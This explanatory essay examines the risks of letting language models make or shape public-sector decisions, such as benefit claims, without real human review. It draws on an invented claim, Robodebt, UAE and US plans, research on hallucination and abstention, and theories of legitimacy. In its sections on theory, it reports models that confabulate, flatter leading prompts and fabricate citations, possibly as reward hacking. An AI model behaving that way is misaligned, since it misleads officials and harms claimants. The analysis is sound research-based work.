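# Risks of using language models for public-sector decisions without human oversight

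## How language models enter government decisions

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict and produce words. Public bodies now use these models to sort grants, summarise asylum interviews, draft regulations and advise officials, and sometimes no competent person checks the output before it takes effect. Unchecked output may be false, contain a judgement about fairness that has no sound basis, or settle a matter that the law or an elected government gave to someone else. The risks are greatest in public decisions, meaning acts of a public body that change someone's rights, duties, money or services, or that set a rule for many people.

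### What a language model does

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. First, they run text through a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and repeatedly adjust those numbers to improve its predictions of the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Then they train it further on sample answers and graded attempts until it follows instructions and answers questions. An official using the model gives it text, such as an instruction and a case file. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Many recent models first write pages of intermediate working in the same way.

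On its own, a language model generates text without looking up facts. It helps if an agency attaches a search tool or includes the statute in the prompt, but the model still produces true and false sentences by the same process, and both read equally well. A fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the model's sources is called a confabulation, or more commonly a hallucination. The model also usually chooses words partly at random, so the same file can produce different answers on different runs.

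Developers can also connect a model to other software, so that some of its output consists of commands to open a record, change a field or send a letter. A language model that carries out a series of actions this way is called an agent.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a cook called Petra loses her job on 3 March when her restaurant closes. She spends most of the following weeks in hospital and claims an unemployment benefit on 2 May. In this invented country, the benefit goes to people who earn less than 900 a month and claim within 28 days of losing their job. An officer may accept a late claim if there was "good reason" for the delay. Petra's file is forty pages long, and the hospital's discharge letter is on page 31.

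Someone has to establish when Petra's job ended, what she earned, and where she was in April. A language model can do part of this work by summarising the file, but the summary could leave out the discharge letter even if every sentence in it is true.

The next step is to apply the rule. Petra claimed after 60 days, so she is late, and her earnings are under the limit. A model can do this step as a classifier, which puts each claim into a category that determines where it goes next. Working from the summary, the model files Petra's claim under "late, no reason given". The "no reason given" part is a confabulation, and it is easy to miss because it follows naturally from the summary.

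If the letter had survived, the claim would have called for discretion, which is an official's freedom under a law to choose between lawful outcomes. Two conscientious officers could disagree about whether a hospital stay is a good reason for a 60-day delay, and both be within the law. A language model can contribute to this decision by recommending an outcome, in this case "refuse". It then needs ethical grounding as well as accuracy: an answer that stays stable when irrelevant details change, reasons that actually determine the answer, and someone answerable for it.

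An agency that denies a claim must give reasons. A language model can draft a polite denial letter that cites the correct section of the act, but it could draft an equally good letter granting the same claim. The quality of the letter is therefore no evidence that anyone weighed the case.

Finally, someone must have the authority to act. The refusal binds Petra only because a statute empowers the agency's officers to make it. If an AI agent enters the refusal in the payment system and sends the letter, the model also performs this final step in place of an officer, whether or not any law authorizes it to.

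Each step used the previous step's output as its input. An officer who joins at the end sees a summary, a category, a recommendation and a letter that are consistent because they all leave out the same information. The risk of each use therefore depends on more than how close it is to the final decision. Even a summary, which seems like the most minor use, can settle the outcome if everyone afterwards works from it.

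### Degrees of human involvement

How much protection Petra has depends on who looks at the claim, when, and with what in front of them.

| Degree | What the agency does | What happens to Petra's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person with the time, the source material, the competence and the power to change the outcome checks every case | The officer finds page 31 and decides whether it is a good reason |
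| Nominal review | A person signs or forwards the output without at least one of those four conditions | The officer reads the summary and signs |
| Checks on a sample | Staff examine a fraction of cases | If the sample is 2%, the odds are 49 to 1 that nobody opens her file |
| Appeal only afterwards | Nobody looks unless the person affected objects | Petra must spot the error and object in time, possibly while still ill |
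| None | Nobody looks, and no objection reaches a person | The refusal stands |

Nominal review causes the most confusion because, like human review, it leaves an official's name on the decision. The two can be distinguished by comparing the time an officer has for each claim with the time needed to read the file. An officer who works seven and a half hours and must clear eighty claims a day has under six minutes for each. Reading a forty-page file at two minutes a page takes eighty minutes, which allows five claims a day. An agency that introduced a model to clear eighty claims a day has in effect decided that the officer will not read the files, even if its manual requires it.

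The other conditions can also fail without anyone noticing. The officer's screen may show only the summary, or the officer may not know how tribunals have interpreted "good reason". The officer may be able to approve a refusal with one click but need a supervisor's consent to overturn it. Even when all four conditions are met, the reviewer is subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

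Official policy tends to describe an official's sign-off but not the time spent on review. The Australian state of New South Wales has an unusually full set of AI policies, which keep officials as the ultimate decision-makers and treat AI systems as tools under their oversight. *Mapping AI's role in NSW governance* (2025) warns that practice may drift from this formal structure as the systems gain autonomy in daily work. The state's review process also exempts commercial AI tools that an agency has not customised, apparently including ordinary chatbot subscriptions. The paper relies on public documents, partly because many government workers its author contacted did not know of the framework or were uncomfortable discussing it. It therefore documents the policies well but provides only weak evidence of how officials work in practice.

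Human review on appeal can also be nominal. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) describes an automated Australian assessment system in which a reviewer, even at the Administrative Review Tribunal, can only order the system to assess the person again. If that account is right, no human can change the result on appeal.

### What is new and what is not

Governments automated decisions long before language models. The oldest systems apply fixed rules, such as refusing an application if monthly earnings exceed 900. They produce the same result for the same input, and a programmer can point to the line of code responsible. Later systems calculated risk scores, using a fixed list of facts about a person to estimate, for example, the probability of fraud. A score is harder to explain than a rule, but the inputs are known and auditors can compare scores with outcomes. Neither kind of system could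 read Petra's discharge letter or write her a letter of reasons. A language model can do both, so governments can now automate exercising discretion and giving reasons, which officials previously had to do themselves. Unlike with a fixed-rule system, a programmer cannot point to a line of code that contains the rule the model applied.

Many of the possible failures are much older than language models, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government looked for welfare overpayments by dividing a person's yearly income by 26 and comparing the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. The system automatically raised a debt where the figures differed, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and nothing in the other half would seem to have hidden A$1,000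 in each of thirteen fortnights. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, against more than 400,000 people. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the scheme's online phase.

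Robodebt did not use a language model. The commission called its automation "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. A language model that could read payslips might well have caught errors that the averaging produced, which is an argument for using the newer technology. But the system also treated an estimate as a fact, nobody checked it, and people had no working appeal. An agency can repeat these failures with any software. In a submission to the commission, Allens Hub (2023), a technology-law centre at the University of New South Wales, argued that automation suits the parts of a decision that follow prescriptive rules, but that most government decisions also need some discretion for the procedure to be fair.

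### Why governments want fewer reviewers

The case for removing human review is strongest when an applicant clearly qualifies. In *Automated decision-making*, the law firm Hall & Wilcox considers full automation preferable in simple cases, such as when a person is eligible for a benefit, visa or payment. Petra would probably gain nothing from waiting three weeks for an officer to confirm that she qualifies. An agency could let software grant the clear claims and send every possible refusal to an officer, who would then have more than six minutes for each. Wrongly granting a claim would still cost public money, but it would not leave the claimant without income.

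The most ambitious official plan goes a good deal further than that. On 23 April 2026 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates announced that it would move half of government sectors, services and operations to agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The reasons, in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, are lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services. In May the government added more accurate decisions to the list, as the Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026) records. The April plan provides for a phased introduction with continuous assessment of performance. It also makes speed of adoption part of how the government will judge its ministers and directors general, and an official with that target has a reason to regard review as delay.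 (The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* quotes the prime minister as naming "quality of implementation" among the measures too.)

Progress so far looks more cautious than the announcement. The first four agents, launched in May, handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, and the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* mostly describes them as helping staff. In August, more than 100 federal officials met to start work on strategy and policy, and *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reported the official line as "Human leads, AI enables". In late November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared technical platform, and the government named 17 partners. Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, lists the targets: training for 80,000 employees, at least 50%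 less time for government operations, and a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of outputs. The last target has no baseline or definition of an error, so it is unclear what would count as meeting it. These announcements also do not give the number of decisions that agents now make alone.

A federal decree-law followed in December. According to Al Amir's *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, federal bodies may use AI systems to make decisions without an amendment to each statute, but they remain responsible for the results and the systems may not exercise discretionary powers. The law keeps existing rights of appeal. TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities* notes that agencies must also tell the people legally affected when AI played a material role. Under such a law, an agent could refuse a claimant who earns too much, but an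 officer would have to decide whether Petra had good reason. The agent could still recommend the answer, and whether the officer then exercises any discretion depends on the quality of the review. For that review, the law requires only oversight "proportionate" to the use, the risks and the system's autonomy. The Cabinet has not yet issued the general rules that could specify how much time and staff this oversight needs.

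In the United States, the pressure to remove human oversight comes from staff cuts. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He said they should run without a person only where the agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks, keeps a buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside, and monitors networks and tools continuously. He also called for regulation.

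These are sensible precautions against an agent that accesses data it shouldn't, or an intruder who takes over an agent. They would not catch Petra's refusal, which an agent could issue with minimal privileges on a perfectly secure network. Rojas was speaking as a security lead, not setting departmental policy on benefits or grants. At the same conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop, mainly on security grounds. Still, Rojas's point about resources is hard to dismiss, because if the staff have gone, a rule requiring a human in every loop will mostly lead to people approving decisions without checking them.

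### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how often real claimants end up where Petra did comes from theory, from court records and investigations, and from monitoring of systems in daily use. Theory gives reasons to expect confabulation, and reasons for and against letting a model decide for a public at all, but it cannot show how many decisions are wrong. Court records and investigations can establish what officials typed, read and signed, as with the US humanities grants that officials sorted with a language model. They are the best evidence that a failure has happened, but they don't reliably show how often failures happen, since most bad decisions never reach a court. Monitoring of systems in daily use, such as the UK's asylum tools, can come closer to measuring the failure rate, but only if someone compares the output with the source documents.

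Tests of models measure the accuracy and consistency of particular versions under controlled conditions, usually without the officer who would use them. Studies of reviewers show whether they catch errors, but volunteers in an experiment do not work under the pressure of a backlog. Legal rules establish what an agency must do, which may differ from what it does. Trials of safeguards show whether a remedy worked in the setting where it was tested.

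The share of claims still wrongly refused after every check would matter most to Petra. Estimating it requires combining at least two of these kinds of evidence. For example, if a model wrongly refuses 5% of claims and reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 2% of all claims are still wrongly refused. Testing the model alone would not show how many errors the reviewers catch.

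## Theory of confabulation and of errors at the scale of an agency

After the hospital letter was dropped from Petra's summary, the model that sorted her claim wrote "no reason given". Researchers can explain fairly precisely why language models fill gaps like this, but they disagree about how to fix the problem. The amount of harm depends partly on the number of claims, because an agency may run the same model on a million of them.

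### Why the first stage of training leaves errors

Most recent work starts from a theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) that connects writing true statements with distinguishing them from false ones. Roughly, a model that cannot distinguish the two will also write false statements, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

To make this exact, divide all plausible statements on a subject into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Then set a test in which half the statements come from error-free training text and half are random picks from E. The model's own probabilities supply the answers: a statement counts as valid if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements. Let errᵢᵢᵥ be the share of wrong answers on this test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err the probability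 that the model produces an erroneous statement when it writes. For any model fresh from the first stage of training,

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text. First-stage training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

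The factor of 2 has two sources. The first is false statements above the cut-off. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The second is true statements below the cut-off, which the model rarely writes. A calibrated model must still assign everything below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training text does, so false statements make up the difference.

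When the model answers prompts, the middle term becomes max|V_c| / min|E_c|, the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones. Suppose 20% of the test answers about birthday statements are wrong. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". With a δ of 0.01, the model's rate of false answers is at least 2 × 0.20 − 2/364 − 0.01, or about 38%.

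This lower bound applies only to first-stage models. Agencies use models with further training, which can break the calibration that the theorem relies on. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never confabulates.

### Facts that appear once

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell right from wrong. Birthdays don't. For arbitrary facts like these, the 2025 paper has a second bound, based on the singleton rate sr: the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

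err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If a fifth of 100 million birthday examples are singletons and δ is zero, the error floor is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much remained unseen.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple word-pair models on film facts and controlling how often each fact appeared. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, false output rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows false output to rise less than the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose. They also fine-tuned language models on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut confabulation by up to 40%, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of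 eight configurations.

Public administration relies on many facts that are rarely written down more than once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor paper, gives town meeting notes as an example. Local fee schedules and one-year amendments to benefits are probably similar, whereas a country's capital appears in many documents and models rarely get it wrong. Book and article references fit this pattern less well, since they usually appear in many places and models still confabulate them. The paper suggests that a neural network stores them less reliably than a database would.

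Petra's file is a different case again, because no training text mentions her. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework behind this work defines a fact as whatever the source of the training text contains. By that standard, even a correct remark about Petra's hospital stay would be a confabulation. The 2025 version handles prompts and fits a case file better, but its singleton bound still concerns recall, so it applies to Petra only by analogy. The letter was missing from the summary, so nothing in the model's input established why her claim was late, and "no reason given" is a likely phrase in files of late claims.

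### Scoring that rewards guessing

Further training could teach a model to abstain, by declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores zero. Of the ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave a little.

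Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column gives the scores for the same answers when each error loses three points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −46.4 |

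On accuracy alone o4-mini wins, with more than three times as many errors.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. An answer that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average, and one that is 70% likely loses 0.2.

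In the 2026 paper, four leading models mostly abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher. The paper also reports results for a simple check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. With one point off per error, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. An agency should probably want this check, even though a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it.

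### Replies and later results

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that scoring is irrelevant. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind most language models, only continues patterns of text, and that its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, so it has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain. They conclude that only an outside system that checks claims against verified facts can stop confabulation.

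The reply is right that a model cannot detect from its own probabilities that a letter is missing from a summary, but it overstates the rest. The 2025 theorem does not depend on transformers or attribute errors to scoring alone, and models' probabilities do carry information about their errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o's confidence, read from those probabilities, strongly predicted whether its answers were correct. It also predicted abstention better than the other measures did, and the model abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species names and found rates of made-up answers from 0.5% to 92%, a range that is hard to reconcile with a flaw that training cannot affect.

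A model may not follow a confidence threshold stated in its prompt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, yet the models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never abstained. Their stated confidence was still useful, because scores improved when software outside the model applied the threshold to it, though they stayed below zero on the hardest questions.

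Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models with the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. So an agency that tells a model to refer doubtful cases, and then sees many referrals, cannot assume that the model is referring the doubtful ones. All the models in these tests are smaller or older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may respond better.

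Developers can also build the penalties into training, with mixed results so far. *KARL* (2026) found that fixed rewards for right, wrong and "don't know" answers can push a model into abstaining far too often early in training, and that the model does not recover. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents similar training failures as a caveat to the programme of Kalai and colleagues. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a method that trains a model to follow stated confidence targets and largely preserves its general abilities.

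*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that even perfect incentives would not give a model an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own rulebook may make that estimate worse. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught seven models new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but six became worse at judging which questions they could answer. In one small model, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its self-assessment fell from fairly informative to close to chance. A further round of training on self-assessment repaired the damage, but an agency would have to know to ask for it.

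### Sycophancy and leading prompts

Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. This leads to sycophancy, a tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. According to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, the danger is greatest when users present their own interpretation and ask for feedback. An officer does this by typing "She had no good reason for the delay, did she?" Asking what the file contains about the weeks between 3 March and 2 May gives the model less to agree with.

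A prompt can be leading without expressing an opinion if it asks for something that may not exist. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to open models before and after their later stages of training. Those stages raised the overall rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations made fabrication much more common in the fully trained models but not in the first-stage ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

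The cause is less certain than the effect. Training may have rewarded answers that look well sourced, or the models may be following the instruction to cite something. The problem for an agency is the same either way, because a refusal letter normally has to cite a legal ground, and a model given a standard prompt that demands one will tend to supply one, whether or not it is valid. This is also a reason to examine how officials worded the prompt used to sort the US humanities grants.

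### Summaries without a false sentence

A summary of Petra's file might read: "The claimant's employment ended on 3 March. She claimed on 2 May, 60 days later. The time limit is 28 days." Every sentence is true, but an officer who relies on the summary will probably refuse the claim. This is an error of omission, which *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* counts separately from fabrication.

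The theory above does not cover omission. It counts a response as an error only if it contains a falsehood, so the summary of Petra's file would be valid. Penalties for false statements could even make omission worse. Kalai and colleagues list leaving out details as one legitimate way for a model to express uncertainty. That is sensible in a biography, but in a benefit claim the doubtful detail may decide the case.

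Omissions are also harder to catch. If the summary had ten sentences, each with a page reference, an officer could check them all in twenty minutes, at two minutes a page, without ever opening page 31. To find what is missing, the officer would have to spend the full eighty minutes reading the whole file, and would also have to know the rule that makes a discharge letter relevant.

### A million claims

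Suppose an agency receives a million claims, of which 1% are ineligible. A model catches 90% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flags 5% of the eligible ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 flags, or 15%, are correct. The model is still correct on 95% of all claims, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but approving every claim would be correct on 99%. Catching every ineligible claim would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%. To make half of the flags correct, the agency would have to cut wrong flags from 5% to about 0.9% of eligible claims.

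Human officers with the same error rates would produce the same table, and if 10% of claims were ineligible, two thirds of the flags would be right. The figures also provide a good argument for automation. Reading the 58,500 flagged files, at forty pages each, takes 78,000 hours, while reading every file takes 1.3 million, so the model lets a much smaller staff concentrate on the claims most likely to be ineligible. This works if officers read each flagged file before deciding the claim, but if the agency automatically refuses every flagged claim, 49,500 eligible people lose their benefit.

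The chance of an error also grows with each step an agent takes to process a claim. An agent that takes ten steps, each 98% reliable and independent of the others, gets all ten right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Out of a million claims, about 183,000 would contain at least one error. For 98% of claims to be entirely right, each step would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

The steps in a real claim are seldom independent. In Petra's claim, one omission led to all the later errors. 98% of claims would have no errors if the errors always fell on the same claims, and 80% would have none if the errors never overlapped, so the independent case is close to the worst one. An agent that checks its earlier work could do better than any of these figures.

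### When one model makes every decision

Suppose that 10,000 of the eligible claimants were late because they were in hospital. If many officers handle these claims, each wrongly refusing 5% independently of the others, about 500 people lose their benefit, give or take a few dozen. If one model handles them all and consistently misses discharge letters, it could refuse all 10,000 and still match the officers' overall error rate of 5% on eligible claims, provided it wrongly refused only 4% of the other eligible claimants.

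A second opinion is also less likely to correct a model's error. If Petra's claim goes to another officer who errs independently, the chance that both wrongly refuse her is 0.25%. If it goes back to the same model, or to another agency that bought the same model, she will probably get the same answer. Officials' errors are not fully independent either, since officials share manuals, training and prejudices. Older software can also fail a whole group at once, as Robodebt did with its single averaging rule.

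Consistent errors can be easier to find and fix, though. In a 2% sample of the hospital claims, a supervisor would find about 10 wrong refusals out of 200 if officers had decided the claims, and 200 out of 200 if the model had. The agency could then reopen every affected claim, and one correction to the prompt or the software might fix the problem for everyone, whereas scattered human errors have no single fix.

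This works only if somebody groups the sampled claims by the reason for the delay, the agency's records contain that reason, and the error is stable. Some researchers use the word "confabulation" only for arbitrary answers that change from run to run, as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* does. Running the same claim several times can expose these errors, but if the model misses a discharge letter every time, only a comparison with the file will reveal the omission. A new version of the model may fail a different group, so the agency would have to repeat the comparison after each update.

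## Political theory on whether a model may decide for a public

Suppose an agency eliminated all these errors. Its model finds the discharge letter on page 31, never confabulates, treats similar claims alike, and refuses only people who don't qualify. It refuses Tomas, a waiter from Petra's restaurant, because his new job pays 1,400 a month and the limit is 900. The decision is accurate and fair, but political theorists disagree about whether he could still object that a model made it.

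One objection to letting a model decide for a public concerns democratic authority, the right to make decisions that bind a public, which comes from law, election and answerability to that public. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) point out in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that scholars have written extensively about whether automated decisions are fair, but much less about why the people who control the systems are entitled to make them. Theorists who do raise the question often confuse legitimacy with something else, such as public acceptance. Acceptance doesn't settle legitimacy, because people may like a system that has no legal basis or dislike a tax office that has every right to collect.

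Authority is also separate from accuracy. If a retired benefits officer let herself into her old office and decided fifty claims correctly, her decisions would bind nobody, because nobody authorised her to make them. The agency could fix this by reappointing her and having her sign the same fifty decision letters. The dispute is about whether a statute could similarly authorise a model, or whether something about the way a model decides prevents this.

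### Reasons that citizens can check

Some democratic theorists start from the fact that citizens disagree about justice, make mistakes and favour their own interests. Under those conditions, they argue, the state must treat people as equals and also let them see that it does. For officials' decisions, this argument from publicity runs as follows:

1. A decision has democratic authority only if it serves the legislature's aims, rests on reasons that connect those aims to the facts of the case, and leaves those reasons open to the people affected.
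2. A machine-learning system sorts a case by its statistical resemblance to other cases, through operations that nobody can fully follow.
3. So a decision that such a system determines lacks democratic authority.

For example, the police may fine a driver whose speed they measured, but they may not fine someone for owning a model of car whose owners often speed, even if that person was speeding.

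The description of machine learning in the second step fits a risk score better than a language model. A language model can give reasons about Tomas's own case, such as his payslip and the 900 limit. But it can justify either result equally well, so the main problem is that there is no assurance that the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision.

Defenders of the argument don't demand reasons at every step. Nobody expects a police officer to explain how she matched a driver's face to a licence, so the driver loses no explanation when a camera does the matching. They also accept opaque systems inside open institutions, provided that the decision to adopt the system was public and reasoned, and that people hear the appeals.

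This weaker version is easier to defend. Many people accept a lottery for places at an oversubscribed school because the choice of a lottery was public and the children had equal claims, even though there is no reason why one child gets a place and another doesn't. The weaker version is harder to defend where a statute defines who qualifies. Tomas and Petra do not have equal claims to the benefit, and each can reasonably expect a reason based on their own file.

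Nevada planned to use AI at the stage that the weaker version reserves for people. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes the planned tool, which recommends rulings on unemployment benefit appeals based on the hearing transcript and the evidence. It was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each recommendation and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they must revise it, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The plan seems likely to produce review in name only, because five minutes is probably too short to read a hearing transcript and only disagreement leads to an investigation.

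A few philosophers hold that a government can be legitimate even if ordinary people cannot tell that it is. If they are right, the refusal Tomas received could be binding even if he cannot check the reasons for it, but he would still have no way to tell it from a refusal that is not binding.

### Explanations owed to the public

The argument from publicity mostly concerns the person who receives the decision. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that public bodies owe explanations mainly to the whole political community. He asks what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it, and holds that a good answer to one question cannot make up for a bad answer to another. In outline:

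1. Those who govern need good aims, proper procedures and a right to govern.
2. That right comes from the authorisation of the governed, who cannot give, check or withdraw it in the dark.
3. So a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials are using their power properly.
4. Citizens cannot find this out about an opaque decision system unless the people who run it can explain it.
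5. So a public body that cannot explain its system lacks full authority for the decisions it makes with it.

Lazar illustrates the need for open authorisation with a town that appoints 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. You cannot establish that this person has any authority over you, and Lazar concludes that the town tried to confer authority and failed.

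The argument leaves room for automation. Petra's agency would have to be able to show, if asked, which rule its system applied, on what evidence, and whether a trivial change to the file would have reversed the result. It would also need a record of who chose the model and wrote its instructions, and of what gave them the power to do so. It would not have to explain the inner workings of a neural network or send every citizen an explanation of every decision. Lazar cites Robodebt as a case where an explanation mattered, because it revealed that the system applied an averaging rule it should not have applied. On this view, secrecy would be a serious breach, and so would a contractor's changing the rule while turning it into software.

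One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has trials to verify the results, and doctors whose interests align with their patients'. Governments often use predictive systems without such trials or shared interests. Sometimes there is no outcome to check the prediction against, as when a judge detains a defendant who was predicted to reoffend.

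This reply is only partly convincing for benefits decisions. Tomas's earnings have a correct value, so an agency can measure how often its model gets such figures wrong. Whether Petra had "good reason" for her delay is a judgment with no correct value to check against, and an agency under pressure to save money does not share her interests. Lazar's position is therefore much stronger for discretionary decisions than for calculations.

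Lazar also compares a community that relies on opaque systems to a person who follows an astrologer's advice and, by luck, does well. That person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why. But communities already depend on many things that few citizens understand, including economic forecasts. Lazar claims only that opacity makes a community *less* self-determining, so it is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of using a model and does not rule out using one.

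### Rule by procedures that nobody can follow

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information and limit how people can take part. Officials may still be present. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate public procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the room for both.
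3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public procedures.

Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good results were all that mattered, a state should hand power to whichever group is most likely to achieve them. Estlund objects that people must be able to understand and accept the reasons for the rules they live under. Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely than experts to fail this test.

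Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item on whichever shelf has space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher fears that public administration could reach the same state through a series of small changes, each justified by its results.

He doubts that human review would prevent this. Reviewers may be unable to follow the system and therefore unable to challenge it. If a few specialists can follow it, everyone else has to trust them, and those specialists then rule in place of the algorithm.

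The demand for participation and understanding is the argument's weak point, because ordinary government often fails to meet it. Few claimants could explain the statute that governs their benefit, and Petra takes part in her case mainly by filling in forms. Danaher accepts that citizens already defer to experts, but he regards this as a compromise to improve on, and he worries that algorithms will widen the gap. He doesn't recommend dismantling the systems, because he thinks their benefits could outweigh some loss of understanding. For example, a tax authority short of staff may catch far more evasion with an algorithm.

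Danaher was writing mainly about data mining, whose patterns are often impossible to put into words. Language models make some procedures easier to understand. Petra, for example, could paste her refusal letter into a chatbot and ask what it means. Danaher considered such personal assistants but had doubts. People would depend on whoever built the assistant, and the players who understood chess best did not make the best human-computer teams, because they were too inclined to overrule the computer. If Petra's chatbot got the agency's model to reverse the refusal, she would have her money but might understand the decision no better than before.

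### The claim to a human decision

The simplest response to these worries is to give everyone a right to have a person decide, and European data protection law contains a version of this right. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that American law is moving in the same direction, especially in criminal justice, but that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for the right and finds each one inadequate. He suggests a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

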